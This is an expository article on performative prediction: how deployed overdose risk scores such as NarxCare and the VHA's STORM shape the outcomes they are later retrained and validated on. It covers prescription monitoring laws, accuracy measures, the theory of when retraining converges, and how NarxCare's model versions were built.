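# Deployed predictors that change the outcomes they forecast: evidence from prescription monitoring and overdose risk scores

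## Prescription monitoring and predictions that change outcomes

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data or outcomes it predicts. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient is likely to overdose may treat that patient differently, and the treatment may raise or lower the chance of an overdose. Doctors and pharmacists in the United States now routinely see such warnings because every state keeps a database of dispensed opioids and other controlled drugs, and companies and health systems compute overdose risk scores from these and other records. A score therefore helps produce the outcomes that people later use to check it or to train new models. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model on people's reactions to its own output.

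A hypothetical patient illustrates the whole loop. She has taken a steady dose of oxycodone for a back injury for six years when her doctor retires. Her new doctor looks her up, as state law requires, and sees her past prescriptions and an overdose risk score well above average. The doctor declines to renew the prescription. In pain and in withdrawal, she buys pills from a dealer that contain illicit fentanyl, an opioid many times stronger than morphine. She dies, and a medical examiner records an unintentional overdose. Some years later, analysts match death records to prescription records to fit a new version of the model. Her death becomes a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and the new version gives higher scores to patients with histories like hers.

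That data doesn't show her counterfactual risk, the risk she would have faced had nobody seen or acted on the score. The analysts see the same entry whether the refusal killed her or she would have died anyway.

Real patients have gone through the first steps on this path. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) follows Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. On the fourth day of a hospital stay in July 2020, a staff member told her she would get no more opioids and mentioned that some scores in her chart were high. The hospital discharged her still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynecologist dropped her as a patient by letter, citing a report from a system named NarxCare. Kathryn came to suspect that opioids and sedatives prescribed to her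 dogs had raised her scores, since such prescriptions go under the owner's name. (The company behind NarxCare told WIRED that pets very rarely push up a score.) Her case does not include an overdose, but it includes two distinct events, discontinuation, which ends a patient's opioid treatment, and dismissal, which ends the patient's place in the practice.

### The databases and the duty to check them

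A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a state database of dispensed controlled drugs, mainly opioids, sedatives and stimulants, that prescribers and pharmacists can consult. All fifty states run one, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2025). Missouri was the last to start one, in December 2023.

Pharmacies supply the data. For each prescription, a Delaware pharmacy must report the drug, the quantity, the approximate number of days it should last, the patient's name, birth date and address, and the prescriber's identity, according to *Mandatory PDMP Use*, PDMP TTAC's compilation of state rules. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)*, a CDC guide, gives a range of reporting delays from under five minutes to a month. Ohio collects reports every 24 hours and also covers gabapentin and naltrexone, which are not controlled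 drugs, as the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *2024-2025 Biennial Report* explains. Since 2024, Ohio's system has also alerted clinicians when an emergency department in the state has treated a patient for a non-fatal overdose. The database therefore now includes some of the outcomes that a risk score is meant to predict, and the clinicians who see them make decisions that affect later outcomes.

A PDMP does not record street drugs and generally does not record diagnoses, so a reader cannot tell from it whether someone who visited four prescribers was collecting pills or had cancer.

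Prescription monitoring data is also available to people other than doctors and pharmacists. In Ohio, licensing boards can use it to look for clinicians who prescribe inappropriately, and police can use it in cases of diversion (the passing of prescribed drugs to other people). Drug courts and hospital peer review committees also have access. A doctor who opens a patient's record therefore knows that others may later use it to examine the doctor's own prescribing.

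Checking a prescription monitoring database was at first voluntary. According to PDMP TTAC's *Mandated Enrollment and Usage*, states then began to require it to increase use. *State Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, from the software vendor MDToolbox, reports that 45 states now require prescribers to check. Requirements vary by state. California requires a check before a patient's first prescription for a controlled drug and at least every six months while treatment continues. Colorado requires one before the second fill of an opioid, and exempts cancer pain, palliative care and several other situations.

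In Alabama, how often a physician must check the prescription monitoring database depends on the patient's daily dose in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that puts opioids of different strength on one scale. The daily dose is the strength of each tablet times the number of tablets times a conversion factor for the drug, divided by the days of supply. Oxycodone has a factor of 1.5, so sixty 10 mg tablets meant to last fifteen days come to 60 MME a day. A physician must look up a patient on that dose twice a year, and a patient above 90 MME a day with every prescription.

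These rules specify when to check the record, but not how to respond to what it shows. Idaho's also requires the prescriber to evaluate the record for signs of diversion or misuse, but doesn't specify what to do about them. The pressure on doctors comes instead from possible penalties. WIRED reports that in most states a doctor who skips a required check can lose their licence, and that prosecutors can pursue doctors who prescribe more than their peers or who prescribe to patients deemed high-risk.

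### NarxCare and STORM

Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health, sells NarxCare, which turns a patient's PDMP record into charts and three-digit scores, among them an Overdose Risk Score between 000 and 999. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) put it in over half of the states. (A larger number in circulation, 44 of 54 state and territorial programs, comes from company statements such as Bamboo Health (2022) and counts every program that runs on the firm's software.)

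The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, built its own Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM). STORM draws on full medical records, refreshes its data every night, and estimates each patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event as a percentage. It lists possible responses next to the estimate, such as a safety plan or a supply of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. AHRQ's *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022) also describes a requirement that a team of clinicians review the cases of the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores.

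### Lookup, score and action

This section distinguishes lookups, risk scores and actions, because evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another. In a lookup, a doctor reads a list of a patient's past prescriptions. A risk score is a number computed from that list or from a fuller record. Actions include refusing a prescription, calling a case review and handing out naloxone, and a doctor can take any of them after a lookup, after seeing a score, or after neither.

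McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, cite research in which some providers used PDMP data to justify refusing treatment or discharging patients, and argue that some clinicians will use NarxCare's score in the same way. This is a sensible expectation, but nobody had tested it. A single number might sway doctors more than a list does because it is quicker to read, or less if they distrust it. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all of which measured how well it predicts but not what doctors did after seeing it or how their patients fared.

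STORM has better evidence, from a randomised trial by the VHA. The trial staggered the dates when facilities had to extend case reviews to more of the patients STORM already ranked as high-risk. Because it varied the requirement to review patients, it cannot measure the effect of displaying a score alone.

In practice the three also arrive together. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), opening the PDMP through NarxCare can satisfy the legal duty to check, and where the state has turned the scores on, a doctor who makes the required check gets them along with the record. A study of a checking law in such a state therefore measures the combined effect of the lookup and the score. Kathryn's story is ambiguous in the same way. The hospital employee spoke of scores and the gynecologist's letter cited a report, but neither account shows whether the decision was based on the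 number or the list of drugs beneath it.

### Opioid use disorder and its treatment

Opioid use disorder is the clinical name for opioid addiction, a pattern of use that a person struggles to control and that damages their health, work or relationships. Almost anyone who takes opioids daily for months becomes physically dependent and will go through withdrawal on stopping, but withdrawal alone does not mean that a patient who takes them as prescribed has the disorder.

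The main medications for opioid use disorder, methadone and buprenorphine, are themselves opioids. They hold off withdrawal and craving without the highs and lows of street drugs, and WIRED reports that they cut the death rate by half or more. Detoxification takes the patient off opioids altogether. Healio's *CDC updates clinical guidance on prescribing opioids for pain* (2022) reports that the CDC's 2022 guideline advises clinicians to avoid detoxification and offer medication, because detoxification raises the risk that the patient will resume drug use and overdose. Buprenorphine is a controlled drug, so prescriptions for it appear in the PDMP alongside prescriptions for pain.

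Tapering means lowering an opioid dose in steps, over weeks, months or longer, so that the body can adjust. The same guideline warns against abruptly stopping opioids or quickly cutting the dose in patients who already take them. Slides for clinicians from the University of Maryland School of Medicine (2023) repeat this warning. A taper and a sudden refusal to prescribe can both appear in a database as a falling dose, but they are very different for the patient.

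### Four measures of accuracy

A model's sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom it flagged beforehand. Using VHA records from 2010 and 2011, STORM's developers estimated that flagging the 8.8 percent of patients with the highest scores would give a sensitivity of 50.2 percent for overdose or suicide events.

WIRED reports that the economist Angela Kilby imitated NarxCare's model using insurance claims and measured the imitation's precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Only 11 percent of the patients in the top 1 percent of scores had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder.

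Precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so some published figures are easy to misread. Bamboo Health's manual reports that the Overdose Risk Score had a precision of 77 percent on its original data, with a sensitivity of 71 percent and a specificity of 79 percent (specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged). These figures are consistent only if the data contain equal numbers of patients who died and patients who lived. The data behind the model had roughly 100 living patients for each death, and at that ratio the same sensitivity and specificity give a precision of about 3 percent.

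Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people by risk. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A model with an AUC of 0.80 orders 80% of such pairs correctly, and one with an AUC of 0.50 does no better than chance.

Calibration is the match between stated risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5 percent, about 50 of them will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every probability would not change the AUC. STORM's percentages can be checked for calibration, but NarxCare's three-digit score is not a probability. It measures how closely a patient resembles people who died of an overdose and, according to its manual, "does not predict" whether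 the patient will die of one.

All four measures compare scores with recorded outcomes, but a doctor deciding whether to renew a prescription needs to know how renewing or refusing would affect that patient.

### Predictions that come true, or fail, because of their use

A prediction is self-fulfilling if its use makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating if it makes the outcome less likely. The prediction for the woman with the back injury may have been self-fulfilling. Her score was high, her doctor refused the prescription, and she died after substitution, the move from prescribed opioids to illicit ones. If the doctor had instead kept the dose steady, prescribed naloxone and booked a visit to a pain specialist, and she had lived, her record would show a high score and no overdose. Anyone computing precision would then count her as a false positive.

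The score is the same in both versions, so which kind of prediction it is depends on what people do with it. Precision can also mislead, because it rises when a high-scoring patient dies because of a refusal and falls when good care saves one.

Ryan Ward's experience shows how a response to a risk score can undermine the score's purpose. Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, had taken buprenorphine for years when his pharmacy stopped carrying it in 2018. According to WIRED, six other pharmacies turned him away. The pharmacist who finally filled the prescription saw a very high Overdose Risk Score on his record, but decided that it made no sense to withhold a drug that prevents overdoses in order to prevent one. If she had also refused and Ward had relapsed and died, the score would have counted as correct.

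Retraining a model on data gathered while its predecessor was in use, then deploying the result, would carry such outcomes into the next model. Retraining is also the least documented step. McElfresh and colleagues noted in 2023 that the VHA had updated STORM's model only once, using data from patients in 2014 and 2015. AHRQ dates the tool's first use to January 2017, so even the updated model was trained on data from patients whose doctors had never seen a STORM score.

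## The theory of performative prediction

If a health system keeps retraining a risk score on outcomes the score has influenced, the model may settle, or it may keep changing indefinitely as each version alters the outcomes used to train the next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematical framework that researchers now use to work out which will happen.

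Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect. Their argument can be shown on a graph of the outcome against the forecast that causes it, with both running from 0 to 1. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. The same question arises in machine learning for a model that makes a separate prediction for each person.

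### Models, data and loss

Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution map, written D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight a risk score gives to each item in a patient's record. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model, meaning how often each combination of record and outcome would occur. Two versions of a score have different distributions if they lead doctors to refuse different patients. Developers generally don't know the map and can learn about it only by deploying a model and observing the results.

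A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z, which here is one patient's record and outcome. A common choice is squared loss, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting an overdose as 1 and no overdose as 0. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

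"Risk" is the statistician's word for average loss here, and has nothing to do with the risk of an overdose.

Because θ appears twice in the formula, a model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the existing data better. Steering means moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. (They call a platform's capacity to steer people through its predictions performative power.)

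A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models that could be deployed. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. In symbols:

- the optimal model θ_PO minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θ)
- the stable model θ_PS minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

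A developer tests whether a model is stable by comparing it with alternatives on the data that the model itself produced. Testing whether it is optimal would require judging each alternative on the data that the alternative would have produced. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that anyone can therefore check stability by collecting data after deployment, refitting, and seeing whether the same model comes back, whereas certifying optimality requires knowledge of deployments that never took place.

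Perdomo and colleagues formalise retraining as repeated risk minimisation. The deployed model, θₜ, produces the data D(θₜ), and the next model, θₜ₊₁, is the θ with the lowest average loss on those data. This idealisation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit each time.

### A group of patients with a 4 percent risk

A small example shows how retraining behaves. It uses a formula from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose that every patient in some group has a counterfactual risk of 4 percent, and that showing doctors a prediction shifts the risk in proportion to its size:

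observed risk = 4% + b × prediction

Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part that does not depend on the model. The number b is the strength of the feedback. It is negative for a self-negating prediction, where higher scores prompt help that works, and positive for a self-fulfilling one.

Analysts fit the first model to data from before anyone saw a score, so it predicts 4 percent. If b is −0.5, deploying this model lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, so 2 percent of patients overdose. The retrained model predicts 2 percent. Patients then get less help because their scores are lower, so the observed risk rises to 3 percent, and the next model predicts 3 percent.

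| Feedback | 1st model | 2nd model | 3rd model | 4th model | Settles near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = −0.5 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 2.67% |
| b = +0.5 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 7.5% | 8% |

The predictions settle at the counterfactual risk divided by 1 − b. Neither end point equals the counterfactual risk, but both are perfectly calibrated, so an analyst comparing predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. With b at +0.5, half of the overdoses happen because doctors use the score.

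Stronger feedback prevents the predictions from settling. If b is −1, they alternate between 4 percent and 0 forever. If b is +1.5, they rise from 4 percent to 10, 19, 32.5 and so on, and the seventh would exceed 100 percent. The formula must break down before that point, but the score would have become a serious hazard long before it did.

In the formula, a prediction of zero is also equivalent to no prediction. But in a clinic, a very low score might change what a doctor does, for example by making a larger dose seem safe.

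### When retraining settles

The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three quantities.

Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The map from a model's parameters to the resulting data distribution is ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance. If we picture each distribution as a heap of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

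The training procedure uses the slope of the loss to determine which way to adjust the parameters. If the loss is β-smooth, a change in the data alters that slope by at most β times the size of the change.

A loss is γ-strongly convex if its curvature, as a function of the model's parameters, is at least γ everywhere. Its graph is a bowl with a single lowest point, and the larger γ is, the less a given change in the data can move that point.

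Retraining provably converges to a single stable model from any starting model whenever ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Deploying them produces data at most εd apart. That shift moves the best-fitting model by at most β/γ times as much, so after one round of retraining the two models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, the gap shrinks every round, and retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For the 4 percent example with squared loss, β and γ both equal 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the theorem applies only when b is between −1 and 1. When ε is one half, ten rounds shrink the gap about a thousandfold.

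Perdomo and colleagues also proved that convergence is guaranteed only when all the conditions hold. If the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex, or if ε reaches γ/β, retraining never converges in some cases. These are worst cases, and a system beyond the bound may still converge.

Developers have some control over the bound because they choose the loss. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, a form of regularisation, which makes the bowl steeper. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining in the example settles if the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it settle however strong the feedback is. With b at +1.5 and δ at 3, the predictions settle at 1.6 percent while the observed risk is 6.4 percent, so the model is badly calibrated. Hardt's main result is that such a model still keeps the direction of the stable signal, which means that if one patient's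 counterfactual risk is twice another's, the first patient's score is also twice as high.

That property depends on feedback being equally strong for everyone. Hardt also gives formulas for feedback that varies between people, which imply that the ranking can reverse. Suppose one patient has a counterfactual risk of 4 percent, and their doctor responds to the score with naloxone and closer care (b = −0.5). Another has a counterfactual risk of 3 percent, and their doctor responds by refusing to prescribe (b = +0.5). Without a penalty, their scores settle at 2.67 and 6 percent. The patient who was safer without the score now has more than twice the other's score, and the observed outcomes match this ranking.

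### Cutoffs and mixtures of models

If outcomes change abruptly at a cutoff, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is always 0 if the number is at least one half, and always 1 if it is lower. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) argues that such jumps are common in medicine because physicians intervene when a predicted risk passes a threshold. The VHA reviews the cases of patients whose STORM scores are above such a threshold.

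The argument is strongest for one patient, or for many patients with identical records. In a large population with scores spread smoothly around the cutoff, a small change to the model moves only a few people across it, so the overall distribution can still change gradually. How much a cutoff undermines the theorem therefore depends on how many patients score near it and how differently doctors treat patients on either side.

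Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the conditions on the distribution map by changing what counts as a solution. They let the developer pick at random from several models for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced. They proved that any no-regret algorithm generates a stable mixture, whatever the map. An algorithm has no regret if, over time, its average loss approaches or beats that of the best single model chosen in hindsight.

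Retraining only on the latest data does not always qualify, as the endless 1, 0, 1, 0 example shows. Refitting to all the data collected so far does qualify in that example, because the predictions then hover around one half, which is the best single prediction for the resulting mix of 0s and 1s.

A practical drawback of the result is the number of models that developers must deploy. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduced that number to roughly the number of parameters in the model, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the precision required. They also proved that, for the least favourable maps, no method can do much better at high precision. If feedback is weak enough to satisfy the older theorem, developers can average the parameters of their mixture into one stable model. These improvements are very useful to an online platform that releases a new model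 every few weeks, but less so to a health system that retrains as rarely as the VHA.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Stable and optimal models are sometimes close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. When L is large, however, the bound is too loose to guarantee that the models are close.

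Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. Every data point equals εθ, where θ is the model's parameter, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting εθ for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, the risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0 and falls as θ moves away from it. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, producing the model that best fits its predecessor's data but performs worse than its predecessor once in use. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0, while the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and approaches its maximum of 0.

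This case meets all the conditions of the convergence theorem. For any ε between γ/2β and γ/β, feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge but strong enough to make the resulting model the worst choice. Miller and colleagues could make the gap between the stable and the optimal model arbitrarily large by widening the range of permitted models.

Calibration does not guarantee low performative risk either. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that developers can always find a calibrated predictor when predictions affect only outcomes, even if the outcomes jump at a cutoff. The proof extends to multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. But Perdomo also gave an example in which such a predictor has the highest possible performative risk. In the example, the chance of an event is one percentage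 point above any forecast of up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is calibrated but has a squared loss of about 0.25, and the forecasts contain no information about who will have the event. A forecaster who always predicts 0 makes the chance 1 percent and has a loss of 0.01.

The 4 percent example behaves similarly. With b at +0.5, the stable prediction of 8 percent has a squared loss of 0.074. If the model predicted 0 for everyone, the observed risk would return to 4 percent and the loss would fall to 0.04. This uninformative model is less calibrated than the stable one but leads to half as many overdoses.

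Developers should not simply aim for the lowest performative risk, because squared loss measures only accuracy, and a harmful model can be accurate by steering patients toward the outcome it predicts. Suppose b is +0.9. Retraining then settles at a prediction of 40 percent, with a loss of 0.24. If a model instead predicted an overdose for every patient, 94 percent of them would overdose, and the loss would be only 0.06 because nearly all the predictions would be correct.

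Perdomo notes that a loss can depend on the outcome itself. A health system that wants to prevent overdoses could therefore choose a loss that counts overdoses instead of prediction errors, and the optimal model would be the one whose use leads to the fewest overdoses. Ordinary retraining cannot find that model because it scores every candidate on past data, in which the number of overdoses is already fixed and so is the same for all of them.

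### The action between the score and the outcome

D(θ) maps the model directly to the distribution of data, without representing the doctor's decisions. If a hospital changes how it responds to the same score, θ stays the same but the distribution of outcomes changes.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) models decisions explicitly for a narrower class of problems. Under outcome performativity, a decision about a person can change their outcome but not the features used to predict it. The paper's example is a school that predicts which students will graduate and chooses whom to help. If the school knew each student's chance of graduating under each possible decision, it could find the best decision for any loss function. A hospital with equivalent knowledge could compare a policy that minimises overdoses with one that also counts untreated pain.

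The assumption is reasonable for a single score, because a doctor's response cannot change the prescriptions a patient has already filled. It is less reasonable over several years. If a doctor refuses a prescription today, the record used to compute the patient's next score will contain one fewer.

Learning the effect of a prediction from ordinary records is also difficult. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved that if a score is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same number for the same record, the data it generates do not, in general, reveal its effect on outcomes. Patients with high scores have different records from other patients, and no two patients with the same record receive different scores. Random variation in the predictions solves this problem. A score that takes only a few distinct values also solves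 it under further conditions, because patients with nearly identical records can then receive different predictions. Both solutions require data on the predictions that were in use, which many datasets omit.

Even a good estimate of this kind describes only how people responded to the score at the time. If the hospital changes its policy on high-scoring patients, its analysts will have to estimate the effect again.

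### Memory and outside change

In the original framework, a model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. But a patient who lost a prescription because of last year's model may be buying fentanyl this year, whatever the new model predicts. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) allows for such histories by replacing D(θ) with a transition map, Tr(d; θ), which gives the next distribution from the current one, d, and the deployed model, θ.

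In one of their examples, only part of the population's behaviour reflects the new model in each period, and the rest carries over from the period before. Suppose that part is a quarter, and that the first model in the 4 percent example would eventually cut the risk to 2 percent. The observed risk would be 3.5 percent after one period and about 3.1 percent after two. Anyone who evaluated the score after the first period would see only a quarter of its eventual effect.

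Memory also makes it harder for retraining to converge. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response to past data as well as to the model. For squared loss, this lowers the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 1/2. They showed by example that, between those two values, retraining can fail to converge with memory where it would have converged without memory.

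Their theorem also requires ε to be below 1. The effects of earlier models then fade, and a given model left in place for long enough leads to the same distribution whatever state the population started in. This matters for overdoses because deaths are permanent, and a move to illicit fentanyl may be very hard to reverse. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity, and they advise treating their guarantees as conditional.

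Overdose rates can also change for reasons unrelated to any score, such as a more potent street supply. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as a blend:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and αₜ is its share. This part weakens the feedback, so the condition for convergence becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest value of αₜ over time. If the model never affects more than half of the data, the permitted sensitivity ε at least doubles.

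The drawback is that the stable model now moves. Lee and Zrnic measure how well retraining follows it by adding up each retrained model's extra loss relative to the stable model at that moment. Their upper limit on this total grows with the distance the stable model moves. Retraining can keep up with slow outside change, but when conditions fluctuate quickly, each new model fits conditions that have already passed.

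Outside change also undermines Hardt's method for recovering both b and the stable signal, which needs only three successive models and no control group. Without outside change, the predictions in the 4 percent example with b at −0.5 are 4, 2 and 3 percent, so they change by −2 and then by +1. Dividing the second change by the first gives b, −0.5. Subtracting b × 4 from the second prediction gives the counterfactual risk, 4 percent.

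Suppose the counterfactual risk rises to 5 percent while the second model is in use. The third prediction will then be 4 percent instead of 3. The same calculation gives a feedback strength of −1 and a counterfactual risk of 6 percent, both of which are wrong. Hardt notes that the method needs further assumptions when conditions vary over time. The analysis also extends to language models retrained on generated text, where outside data have a similar stabilising effect.

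### Four claims to test

The theory supplies four claims that evidence on prescription monitoring and overdose risk scores can test.

1. The current model fixes the distribution of outcomes, regardless of what came before it. This is a modelling assumption of the original framework, which Brown and colleagues relax. Lasting harm from a past refusal would count against it.

2. Researchers can study a model apart from the action attached to it. This too is a modelling assumption, and it comes with any map whose only input is θ. It is reasonable as long as people keep responding to a given score in the same way.

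3. Retraining settles when feedback is weak. This is a theorem for smooth, strongly convex losses, but whether the feedback from a real score is weak enough is a question for measurement. Both Perdomo and colleagues and Brown and colleagues illustrated retraining with simulated loan applicants. The applicants' starting records were real, but the researchers wrote the rules for how they would respond.

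4. A stable, accurate model need not be a good one. Miller and colleagues and Perdomo proved that such models exist, using "good" to mean a low loss on the data a model produces. Their constructions do not show how common the problem is.

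## How overdose risk scores are built and validated

The model behind NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score (θ in the notation of performative prediction) is a short list of weights on items in a patient's prescription record. Its label is unintentional overdose death, so the weights depend on whose deaths the developers counted and which drugs were killing people at the time.

### Deaths in one state

An early version came from Ohio. According to *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial on the Texas prescription monitoring site, the developers compared people who died of an overdose in 2014 with people who did not. They tested more than 70 variables using machine learning and logistic regression, which weights each input, adds the results and converts the total into odds. The tutorial reports that patients who score 900 or more have over 300 times the risk of those who score below 200, and that the risk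 doubles about every 100 points. It also warns that an old pattern of heavy use can keep the score high for a patient who has filled no prescriptions in the past year.

Ohio counted 2,482 unintentional overdose deaths in 2014. The developers used only the 1,687 people they could match to a prescription record, according to the conference slides *How to Predict Overdose Death with PDMP Data and Advanced Analytics*. Ohio kept identifiable records for three years, and the death data arrived in June 2015, so someone whose doctor stopped prescribing in 2011 and who died of a heroin overdose in 2014 would be missing. Paid consultants carried out the first public test of the scores with the company's sponsorship, and they also used only Ohio deaths, according to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025).

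By 2023 the company had a larger model, which Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) calls version 1. Its developers used more than 5,000 deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016 that autopsies had attributed to unintentional overdose. They compared the people who died with 500,000 patients of matching age and gender who had prescriptions for controlled drugs and had not died of an overdose.

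Version 1 has nine inputs. Four measure opioid doses: the total over the past year, the total over two years, the total from more than a year ago, and the number of prescriptions above 120 MME a day. Two measure sedative doses. The other three count the patient's pharmacies over two years, prescribers over two years, and prescribers over the past 180 days. The past year's opioid total carries the most weight, at 25 to 30 percent.

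This is a case-control design, in which researchers choose how many living patients to include for each death. Because they set that ratio, they can't use the data to estimate how likely a patient is to die. They can still compare the odds of death between groups, and the company publishes these comparisons as odds ratios, meaning the odds of death in one band of scores divided by the odds in the lowest band.

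### A new formula for the same deaths

Bamboo Health began work on version 2 in 2021 and has tested both versions on data from a second state, covering about 400 patients who died and 32,000 others from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the odds ratios.

| Score | Version 1, original data | Version 1, second state | Version 2, original data | Version 2, second state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000–199 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
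| 200–299 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 400–499 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500–599 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 182.4 | 4.8 (500 and above) |
| 600–699 | 19.3 | 4.4 (600 and above) | 370.9 | |
| 700–799 | 27.9 | | 629.5 | |
| 800–999 | 29.3 | | 841.3 | |

In the second state, version 1 flagged 63 percent of the patients who died and 59 percent of those who lived, barely better than flagging people at random. More than half of those who died had scored below 200. Bamboo Health gives two reasons. Illicit opioids, which the database does not record, had become a much larger cause of death. More patients were also taking medication for opioid use disorder, which version 1 counts as part of the opioid dose. Of the people who died, 7 percent had such medication on record in the original data and 23 percent in the second state.

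Version 2 did better, flagging 75 percent of those who died and 27 percent of those who lived. But above 200, higher scores added little information. Patients who scored 500 or more had 4.8 times the odds of death of those in the lowest band, compared with 3.8 times for patients in the 300s. Bamboo Health cautions that few patients scored 500 or more. Even so, the upper end of the confidence interval for that group is 8.7, far below the 182 or more in the original data.

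The second version uses new inputs but apparently the same deaths, since the published counts for the original data add up to 5,247 people who died and 525,247 who did not for both versions. This change is not retraining in the sense of performative prediction, because the second version was not fitted to outcomes that the first version influenced. The first version cannot have existed before mid-2015, when Ohio's death data arrived, so few if any of the 5,247 deaths could have followed from a doctor's response to an Overdose Risk Score. Some could have followed from a lookup in a state prescription database, since states already ran these (Ohio's dates from 2006).

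A history of medication for opioid use disorder has the largest weight of version 2's ten inputs, at 30 percent. A count of high-risk prescriptions is second, at 19 percent, and it includes buprenorphine, so a patient who takes buprenorphine for addiction scores on both. It makes sense for these inputs to raise the predicted risk, because someone who takes the medication probably has the disorder, and people with the disorder die of overdoses more often. But using the score to guide treatment is dangerous, because the medication lowers the risk. Logistic regression finds characteristics associated with death, whether or not they cause it, and a doctor who tries to reduce the score by stopping buprenorphine may kill the patient, as Ryan Ward's pharmacist recognised.

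Being male contributes another 16 percent, and age up to 6 percent. These weights are puzzling because the developers had matched the two groups on age and gender, which should remove most of the difference the model could learn from. In one of Bamboo Health's own examples, a 56-year-old man whose only recent prescription is for testosterone scores 320 because of his age and sex, so no decision about opioids could lower his score.

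Version 2 displays 000 when an input is missing. The manual defines this code, but a hurried doctor could easily mistake it for the lowest possible risk.

### STORM's wider outcome

The VHA built STORM using data on 1,135,601 patients, nearly everyone to whom it had prescribed an opioid in 2010, and modelled which of them went on to have an overdose or a suicide-related event. Because the data preserve the true ratio of patients with events to patients without, STORM can express risk as a percentage. The VHA's case reviews cover patients in the top risk tier.

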